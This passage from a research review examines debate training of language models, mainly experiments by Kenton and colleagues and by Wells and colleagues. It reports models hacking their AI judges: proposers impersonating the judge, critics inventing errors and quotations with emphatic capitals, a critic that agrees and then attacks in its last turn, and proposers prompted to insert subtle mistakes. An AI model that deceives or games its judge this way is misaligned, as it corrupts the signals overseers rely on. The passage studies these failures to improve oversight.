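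Slower training probably doesn't explain the whole result. Accuracy under debate leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level, and late solutions didn't contain the impersonation that filled the baseline's late solutions. But a baseline trained for longer at the reduced rate would be a fairer comparison.

The team also checked whether both players kept changing while the results stayed stable. They paired proposers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the win rates showed no clear sign of cycling. This is mild evidence against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters become honest and then forget how to expose lies.

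Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate didn't match RLVR's performance. They suspect that debate peaked higher than the baseline because the judge stayed accurate, which let the proposer learn mathematics for longer before persuasion became more rewarding.

### What the players wrote

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to act as an honest broker. Both prompts led to the same adversarial behavior, because the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

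The trained critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer had to find the minimum of a product of two sums of fractions. It calculated a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed that the minimum occurred there. The critic objected that no suitable numbers reach that limit, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution in that case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer. It never found the correct minimum, but the flaw was enough to show that the answer was wrong. The error would have been easy to miss, because the proposer's minimum was about 15.86 and the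 true one is about 15.97.

Another debate concerned three logarithms that form a geometric sequence. The proposer had solved the problem correctly, but the critic claimed it had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through that case, found that the proposer had handled it correctly, and accepted the solution.

Kenton and colleagues chose these debates as illustrations, so the debates don't show how often the judge recognized a bad objection. The stable MCC is better evidence of that. Debate also didn't remove every bad habit, as late in training the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

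### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself may benefit little from a critic. The researchers therefore made the judge depend more on the debate by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

The lone proposer hacked the weakened judge faster than it hacked the ordinary judge. Two-turn debate resisted hacking better, and three-turn debate did best, both in the stability of the judge's MCC and in the accuracy of the proposer's answers. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

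MCC started lower in debates with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than in two-turn debates with the ordinary judge, but it declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a low MCC makes learning slower. This is plausible because a judge that errs at random still rewards right answers more than wrong ones on average, so the proposer can learn from enough verdicts. But if the judge's errors increase during training, the players may be learning to cause them.

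The rebuttal may be useful mainly during training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic, without training, left the quality of the judge's labels essentially unchanged, but it does not rule out a benefit in training.

The transcripts with the weakened judge are less encouraging than the judge's accuracy figures. In two-turn debates, the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it emphasized these claims with bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections almost always concerned mistakes in copying something from one line to another.

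Rebuttals gave the proposer a chance to correct such claims. In one three-turn debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but didn't identify any error. The proposer explained why the derivative was right, and the judge accepted the correct solution. But the proposer also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic in its rebuttals.

A proposer can still learn from training against a dishonest critic. Suppose the critic defeats 30% of correct solutions by inventing errors and 60% of wrong ones with its objections. Correct solutions still earn more reward, so training still favors them. If the critic became able to defeat both equally often, the proposer would learn nothing about mathematics from the verdicts. The researchers regard the improvement in the proposer's first turn as tentative evidence for debate, but they had hoped for better behavior in the later turns.

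### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to solve each problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, then introduce one subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, that would change the final answer. The judge had its usual instructions.

At first, the proposer often did this clumsily. One problem was to find the smallest positive integer for which the number and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer tried five cases, found that none worked and then gave 1,024 as the answer. The judge miscalculated the eighth root several times and asserted that 1,024 was the known answer, but eventually rejected it correctly because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. In other solutions, the proposer mentioned that it was supposed to give a wrong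 answer.

Training largely reversed the effect of the deceptive instructions. Accuracy started much lower than usual but reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. Late in training, the proposer's behavior was indistinguishable from that of a proposer without those instructions. With the ordinary judge, debate again resisted hacking better than the baseline. The researchers think the proposer found it easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake.

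With the weakened judge, the lone proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions. It then began to hack the judge, though more slowly than a proposer with the ordinary prompt. Its rewards were already high by then, which may have left less to gain from further hacking.

In one version with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead, by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. It still invented arithmetic errors after training, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate than in ordinary debates. The proposer nevertheless reached roughly the same peak accuracy. As long as the critic was rewarded for defeating the proposer, inventing errors in correct solutions was consistent with both its instructions and its reward.

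Wei and colleagues found that instructions to avoid dishonest strategies lost their effect when models were rewarded only for persuasion. In DeepMind's experiment, the reward similarly weakened the effect of the proposer's instructions to deceive, but also of the critic's instructions to be an honest broker. In both experiments, the reward influenced the models' behavior more than the prompt did.

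Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that deceives because its prompt tells it to may abandon the behavior more readily than one that learned to deceive in earlier training. They left the second kind of model for future work.

### Simpler alternatives

The team tried several methods that use less compute. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two solutions to the same problem and gives a reward of 1 to the one it judges better and 0 to the other. Seeing a correct solution might keep the judge from accepting a convincing wrong one. But the policy hacked this reward faster than the baseline's, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.

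Another method required the proposer to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics. This loss of accuracy resembles the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues described.

These failures suggest that the baseline is not easy to improve, but other defenses remain untested. An obvious one would be to remove or penalize text written as if by the judge or the critic, which appeared in nearly all the baseline's late solutions. The policy might then find another trick, as the researchers' view of strong optimization would predict. Even so, comparing the critic with such a baseline would show whether it works better than a few rules against known tricks.

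An untrained critic did not help either. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, results were no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. The same was true when the rules allowed a draw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train together with the proposer. A frozen critic can't adapt when the proposer finds an argument the critic fails to answer, so the proposer may learn to defeat both the critic and the judge. But the team gives few details of these runs, and they are much weaker evidence than the main comparison.

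### Rewarding the critic for the truth

In the main experiment, the critic's reward leveled off early. The critic may have been unable to detect errors, or it may have detected them but been unable to convince the judge. To find out which, the team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers in the reward.

In one version, the critic acted as a judge and earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, even on validation problems, which shows that the model could learn to recognize many errors.

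In the other version, the critic earned reward only when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones. Its reward rose slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have too rarely changed its first assessment, but the team didn't determine which.

The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that the critic had more trouble convincing the judge of the truth than finding it. A critic that knows a solution is wrong can't improve the verdict unless it can explain the error in a way the judge can follow. Kenton and colleagues therefore see the difficulty of convincing the judge as a limit on what debate can achieve. In the ordinary game, the critic can also win by exploiting the judge's blind spots, which may be easier to learn than explaining a real error.

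### What happened without a word limit

All the successful debate runs limited the length of the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic replaced the proposer as the player hacking the judge. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored verbose arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The order of the turns helps the critic. Kenton and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that the critic reads the solution before writing, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible objection. This is useful in one sense, because a solution must be overwhelmingly convincing to win, but the critic's advantage doesn't depend on finding real errors. Even in the successful runs, the critic used capital letters and insisted that the judge rule against supposedly catastrophic flaws.

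Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy, so the method doesn't depend on one exact limit. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. The limits also restrict honest criticism. The objection to the minimization problem took only a few sentences, but an error that depends on several earlier steps may take longer to explain to a weaker judge. Looser limits might help an honest critic explain such errors, but might also give a dishonest critic more opportunity to mislead.

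The runs without a limit help explain why Kenton and colleagues expect unrestricted debate training to end in judge hacking. They acknowledge that balancing the game took care and iteration. The main experiment never used correct answers in the reward, but they helped the team see how badly the unrestricted game had failed. On a task without known answers, a developer would still notice the critic winning nearly every debate, but could not tell from the reward alone whether the critic was fooling the judge or most of the solutions were bad.

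The experiment also provides limited evidence about the quality of reasoning, because the accuracy measure checked only final answers. The researchers read transcripts, partly with automated help, to see how behavior changed, but they don't know exactly which hacking behaviors debate prevents or why the judge remains accurate. The models kept using shortcuts, which suggests that their answers may have improved more than their arguments.

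Debate training also uses more compute because it takes more steps to reach its peak performance, and learning one role may interfere with learning the other because both share the same weights. Separate models would avoid this interference but double the memory required. The judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, so the results may not apply to a human judge or to a policy far more capable than its judge.

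The most important untested case is a task without a checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models on such tasks and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for ground truth. But the stronger judge might share some of the training judge's blind spots, as Yue and Vance's judges did.

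## Debate training in which the critic misleads the judge

When the DeepMind team removed the word limit, the critic learned to mislead the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. In another experiment from 2026, the critic also learned to mislead the judge, but the proposer's answers kept improving. Earlier debate training could not have produced this result because it assigned each debater a side.

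### Earlier training with assigned sides

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2. They argued about reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, each reduced to two possible answers. The debater could read the passage, but the judge could not. For each question, the same debater argued for both answers, writing each argument without seeing the other. A program checked the quotations against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched. The reward was zero-sum between the two arguments.

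Training made the debaters more convincing, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their skill and the judge's accuracy. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% while the judge was also learning from the correct answers. Both figures were measured with the same range of debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find an improvement in judge accuracy. It trained 8-billion-parameter Llama debaters on harder questions from the same dataset. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, was not updated during debate training. It was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated example debates. Training a single model to persuade the judge without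 an opponent produced no such improvement.

The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the text, while the lone persuaders mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Their win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone persuaders, which suggests that the lone persuaders had learned what convinced the training judge in particular.

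But Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the debaters helped the judge by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers written by models that had never seen each other's arguments. It was also as accurate after one round of speeches, when the debaters had no chance to reply, as after two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the evidence for both answers side by side.

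The researchers in both experiments assigned the debaters' answers, so training could not teach a debater to prefer the correct one. A developer who plans to use only the model's first answer needs to know which answer the model gives when it is free to choose.

### A critic that attacked every solution

Lennie Wells and colleagues gave the proposer that choice in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own. The proposer solved problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was usually the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but in separate runs it was the original Qwen model.

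The experiments tested two versions of the debate. In the two-turn version, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. The critic speaks last in both versions. The players reason privately before their first turns. Each speech and each piece of private reasoning is limited to 768 tokens (words or word fragments).

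At each training step, the researchers ran eight debates on each of 64 problems and compared each player's rewards across each problem's eight debates. They also trained a single persuader on the judge's verdicts and another model with RLVR.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than single-persuader training and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

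In the four-turn debates, however, the judges became less accurate. The Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final statement. This left the proposer with no objection to answer in its rebuttal and no turn in which to respond to the attack.

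#### How strong the evidence is

Wells and colleagues present the runs as an illustration and don't claim that one method is better. The accuracy curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other experiments were consistent with them. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the single persuader's, and admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. The debaters' prompts contained a note about seeking the truth, but they didn't test its effect.

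These weaknesses matter most for the claim that debate produced better proposers than single-persuader training. They matter less for the evidence of judge hacking, because the researchers had chosen prompts that led to sensible debates before training, which would have made spurious criticism less likely. The hacking also appeared with two very different judges.

### The last word and the missing reward for honesty

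Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's misleading arguments to two flaws in the debate protocol. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest about a correct one. It also speaks last, so nobody can answer its final claims. The researchers expect similar behavior from other models and on other tasks.

They suggest either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether changes like these would make the protocol robust or whether each would only lead to a subtler failure.

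The penalty's effect depends on who decides whether a criticism is spurious. If the same judge decides, a proposer could benefit from calling every objection spurious, and a judge that gives in to emphatic language might believe it. DeepMind's experiment came closer to rewarding honesty directly by rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, but it required known answers, and the critic learned slowly.

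*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) suggests fixes based on American competitive debating, where the side defending the proposition speaks first and last, and neither side may introduce new arguments in its closing speeches. The second rule would forbid a critic from agreeing at first and then attacking without warning. In the discussion of the proposal, a researcher and former debater adds that simultaneous final statements could still encourage both players to save their best arguments for the end. He suggests combining simultaneous statements with a rule that an argument must appear in the first speech unless it answers something new. He also revives an idea from Barnes and Christiano that lets either player give up some reward for another round, which a proposer could use to answer a false accusation.

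Arnesen and colleagues have already used simultaneous final speeches in debate training, but they didn't compare them with speeches given in turn. The ban on new arguments depends on the judge, which has to remember what the critic said earlier to notice that its final argument is new. Human debaters also adapt to their rules. Policy debaters have a fixed time for each speech, so they often read aloud at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments.

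DeepMind's three-turn debates, in which the proposer spoke first and last, provide some evidence about the effect of speaking last. With the weakened judge, these debates were more resistant to reward hacking than the two-turn debates, which ended with the critic. But the third turn gave the proposer both a rebuttal and the last word, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Comparing three-turn and four-turn debates with the same models and judge would be a better test, because the proposer gets a rebuttal in both, but the critic can answer it only in the four-turn debates.

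### How the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

A proposer can learn even from debates against a dishonest critic, as long as correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when this happens for GRPO with a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a right answer and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The direction of learning depends on the gap between them:

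J = a − b

If J is positive, training makes right answers more common. If J is zero, training doesn't consistently favor right or wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

The average reward drops out of the calculation. If a share c of the answers is right, the average reward is ca + (1 − c)b. Subtracting this from the reward for each kind of answer gives

right answers: a − average = (1 − c)(a − b)

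wrong answers: b − average = −c(a − b)

Both results depend on the gap and on the share of right answers, but not on how often the judge accepts answers overall.

In a hypothetical example, a proposer gives 100 solutions, 80 of which are right. The table shows four ways the judge might respond, depending on what the critic has learned.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC | Gap (J) |
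|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 95% | 70% | 0.90 | 82% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Harsh critic, more convincing when the solution is wrong | 50% | 5% | 0.41 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Critic that wins equally often against any solution | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Critic more convincing when the solution is right | 10% | 20% | 0.12 | 24% | −0.12 | −0.10 |

With the harsh critic, the judge rejects half of the correct solutions, and its accuracy falls by 23 percentage points. Yet the proposer has more to gain from being right than before. A correct solution now earns 0.09 more than the average, compared with 0.05 at the start, and a wrong one earns 0.36 less, compared with 0.20. The judge's accuracy still falls sharply because it depends mainly on how the judge treats correct solutions, which make up 80% of the total.

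The judge is about equally inaccurate in the last two rows, but the proposer would learn nothing about mathematics from training with the third critic. With the fourth, wrong solutions earn more reward than right ones, so training would make the proposer worse, even though the average reward is higher.

This explains how Wells and colleagues could see accuracy rise while the judge rejected more correct solutions. They suggest that the proposer still had an incentive to give the best solution it could, even when the judge was likely to reject it. But the size of the gap can't be calculated from the rise in false rejections alone, because it also depends on how many wrong solutions the judge accepted.

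#### Where the explanation may fail

GRPO normally also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers, p, then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The last two factors make learning slow when almost all answers are already right or already wrong. As long as J stays positive, the model predicts that a noisy judge delays learning but doesn't lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches. In tests on Python programming, Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the rewards, and a small Qwen model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

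Those errors were random, whereas a critic looks for errors it can cause. As the critic improves, it may shrink the gap or reverse it. The equation still holds at each moment, but it can predict the final accuracy only if J keeps the same sign. The gap can also differ between problems. For example, if the critic finds a convincing false objection to every correct geometry solution, the proposer may get worse at geometry while it improves elsewhere.

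A very successful critic can also stop the proposer from learning, even if the gap doesn't become negative. If the judge accepts only 5% of solutions, there is a 66% chance that it rejects all eight attempts at a problem. The attempts then earn the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly proves that training on human preferences is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, however accurate the reward model is.

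This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit, where the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the gap may have become negative, since a gap of zero would only have stopped the proposer from improving.

### Why the two experiments differ

Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved the proposer but made judge hacking worse, whereas DeepMind's main result is that debate training reduces reward hacking. The table lists differences between the studies that might explain the conflicting results and shows whether anyone has tested them.

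| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of critique | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Only in DeepMind's setup |
| Room for improvement | Policy had largely mastered the problems | Policy started at about two thirds correct | No |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No limit | No |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, normal or weakened | Separately in each experiment |
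| Measure of the judge | Accuracy and rejections of correct solutions | MCC | Needs no new training |

#### Word limits

The most direct evidence concerns the length of the critique, because DeepMind's team trained critics with and without a limit. Wells and colleagues allowed each critic 768 tokens, or more than 500 words of ordinary English, which is over three times DeepMind's highest limit. A shorter limit might therefore have prevented some of the hacking.

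But the length of the critique can't be the whole explanation. The proposer's accuracy collapsed when DeepMind's critic had no word limit, while the proposer trained by Wells and colleagues kept improving against a critic with plenty of space. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues also relied on harsh language and a late change of position, which don't require many words. DeepMind's critic relied on emphatic language even under a word limit.

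#### Room for improvement and private reasoning

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the difficulty of the problems. They point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. At DeepMind, the policy still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

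If nearly all solutions are right, the critic rarely encounters a real error and may have almost no way to earn reward except by raising false objections. A short limit on private reasoning adds to the problem, because checking a solution to a hard problem can take more than 768 tokens, while a general accusation requires no checking.

The limit could also explain some of the proposer's improvement. A model that often runs out of space can become more accurate by learning to reach its answer sooner, without learning any new mathematics. This could also explain why accuracy rose for the single persuader and RLVR. Training the Qwen model with a longer limit, or on problems it couldn't yet solve, would test these explanations, but neither group reports such a run.

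#### Judge strength

Both groups varied the judge in their experiments and found that a stronger judge resisted the critic better. False rejections increased more slowly with the Qwen judge than with the Llama judge, but they still increased. In DeepMind's two-turn debates, the normal judge was much more robust than the weakened one.

These tests don't show how Llama 3.1 8B compares with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the same debates. The Qwen judge's accuracy was almost perfect before training and then declined, so a judge that can check solutions at the start won't necessarily resist a trained critic. The decline also supports the view of Wells and colleagues that the rules cause at least part of the problem.

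#### What counts as a worse judge

The two groups also measured the judge differently. In the invented example, the harsh critic lowers the judge's accuracy from 82% to 59%, but MCC rises from 0.33 to 0.37. One group could therefore report a failing judge and the other a stable one from the same debates.

MCC is more closely related to what the proposer learns. For a judge that accepts or rejects each solution, some algebra gives

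J/σ = MCC / √[c(1 − c)]

so at a given level of accuracy, MCC is proportional to the signal that GRPO uses. Accuracy matters more to someone who wants to rely on the verdicts themselves, for example to decide which solutions to use. Wells and colleagues could calculate MCC from their existing debates, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. It would not change what the transcripts show about the critic's behavior.

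The single-persuader runs also differ. In DeepMind's runs, the lone proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the lone proposer kept improving, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate prevents such a decline, which is the main benefit DeepMind reports. Longer training might have produced the same decline, or the problems may have been so easy for the model that correct solutions remained the simplest way to convince the judge.

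It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the single-persuader baseline, but Kenton and colleagues also cite best-of-N tests in which adding a critic helped and optimizing it added little. Wells and colleagues had not yet trained a proposer against a frozen critic. A frozen critic could not learn to make spurious attacks, but the proposer might learn to defeat it.

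## How the choice of AI judge changes the result

In both of the 2026 debate-training experiments, a stronger judge was harder to mislead. But training runs are expensive and each uses one judge, so most comparisons of judges are done without training the models. Researchers collect answers and arguments, show them to a judge under different conditions, and compare its verdicts with ground truth.

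Such a test covers only persuaders that have not adapted to the judge, so a judge that passes can still fail in training.

### What the judge can see

In early tests by Khan and colleagues, judges could not read the story that the debaters were arguing about, and more persuasive debaters led them to more accurate verdicts. Later in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton paired weak judges with stronger debaters in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe that team's results as weak or null where the judge could see the same information as the debaters. They say debate also helps less on reading questions when the judge can read the passage. Some of the original benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking arguments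 better.

In DeepMind's training experiment, the judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden passage to quote. Results from debates where some of the text is hidden from the judge are weak evidence about whether a critic would help in this experiment.

The comparison between debate and a lone adviser also depends on the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker says that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that gullible does badly with a lone adviser, which can make debate look good by comparison. Arnesen and colleagues used a better-calibrated judge in their follow-up, and debate still did better.

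A judge should also notice when it has too little evidence to decide. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave open models 300 real-world claims, each with a packet of passages that included fact-checkers' findings. When the packets contained only passages about other claims, the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from the models' memory, or from a passage that happened to be relevant. With a judge like this, a persuader could sometimes earn reward without supplying any evidence.

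### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see everything. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw the solution alone or with the proposer's further defense of it.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work, adds mathematics problems.

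They scored the judges by macro-F1, which treats correct and incorrect solutions as equally important. For each of the two kinds,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

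| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defense | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
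| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, full debate beat the defended solution by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, it led judges to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and reject right ones about as often.

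Rebuttals rarely changed these verdicts on untrained debaters. In the successful pairings, the judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

The size of debate's advantage depends on what it is compared with. In mathematics, all three judges did worse when they saw the proposer's defense than when they saw the solution alone, so part of debate's gain comes from undoing that damage. With gpt-oss, the judge scored as well on the solution alone as in a full debate. The DeepMind baseline resembles the "solution only" column, and debate clearly improved on that column in only four of the eight pairings.

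The measured benefit of debate also depends on the score used. For the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, debate raised macro-F1 by about 16 points over the defended solution but accuracy by only 2.5 points.

#### Why some judges benefited

Elasky and colleagues explain the code and logic results by how well the critic and the judge could classify solutions on their own. The critic was better at this than the judge in the successful pairings, but the two were about equal in the two unsuccessful ones, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. Every pairing had a model that was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

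The judge also had to check what the critic said. The researchers reviewed a sample of responses for whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did this in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so only 16% to 31% of the time, and otherwise mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always did their own checking. The same two pairings failed to meet both requirements, so the experiment can't show which requirement matters more.

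Even a judge that did its own checking relied heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on code was about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that the judge often just endorsed the critic's opinion.

This dependence does little harm as long as the critic tries to be right. The critic in these tests was free to agree with the proposer, and one commenter objected that the method was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than a debate. DeepMind's critic, by contrast, earned reward only by defeating the proposer. A judge that improves by trusting an honest critic may be the most vulnerable to a critic trained to win.

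#### Larger models as judges

A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters classified 186 of the 300 claims correctly, and one with 27 billion classified 156 correctly. For 151 claims, the larger model answered that there was not enough information, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When the larger model decided, it was right slightly more often (81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one). Both models ran in a compressed form with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so their ranking might change in normal use.

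It is unclear whether the stricter judge would be better for training. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more serious error because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward. In Yue and Vance's experiments, however, false rejections were the more serious error because they taught a model to refuse many questions it could answer.

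A judge's ability to solve the problems may predict how well it judges better than its size does. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of fifteen models in which the models that were better at solving a problem were also better at checking answers to it. Errors by strong models were also much harder to detect than errors by weak ones. A frozen judge will therefore probably find errors harder to detect as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge.

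### Selecting arguments instead of training

Elasky and colleagues did not select their debaters' arguments for winning. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, added pressure to win by using best-of-N to favor the responses that best persuaded the judge. For each of 28 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 50,000 responses per question, at a cost of about $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

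From a pool of N solutions, the team can calculate how often best-of-n would choose each one. If r is a solution's rank, with N for the highest score, then

probability of choosing it = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution is chosen 18% of the time. The same calculation with the ranking reversed determines which critique the critic chooses. The team can therefore strengthen one player without changing the other, which is hard to do in training.

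When the team strengthened only the proposer and showed the judge no critique, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but fell on programming problems, where the judge still became more convinced. This is judge hacking, and it also appeared on formal proofs written in the Lean language.

Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, reduced the hacking on both tasks and raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals also changed little. Selection did raise accuracy when the team applied it to the proposer, as long as the judge also received a critique. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly because averaging the judge's score over many of them reduces noise.

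On programming and puzzles, extra reasoning did not fully replace the critic. Letting the judge reason before it answered the programming questions improved the results when there was no critic, but made little difference when there was one. Giving the proposer as many extra tokens as a debate would use helped less than a debate on programming and puzzles, but more on proofs.

#### A winning argument with the wrong number

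Some of the selected critiques were less sound than their success suggests. In one problem, the task was to find the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point in a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer it had. Two critiques tested the formula on a network with a center and two end points, where the formula gives 6.

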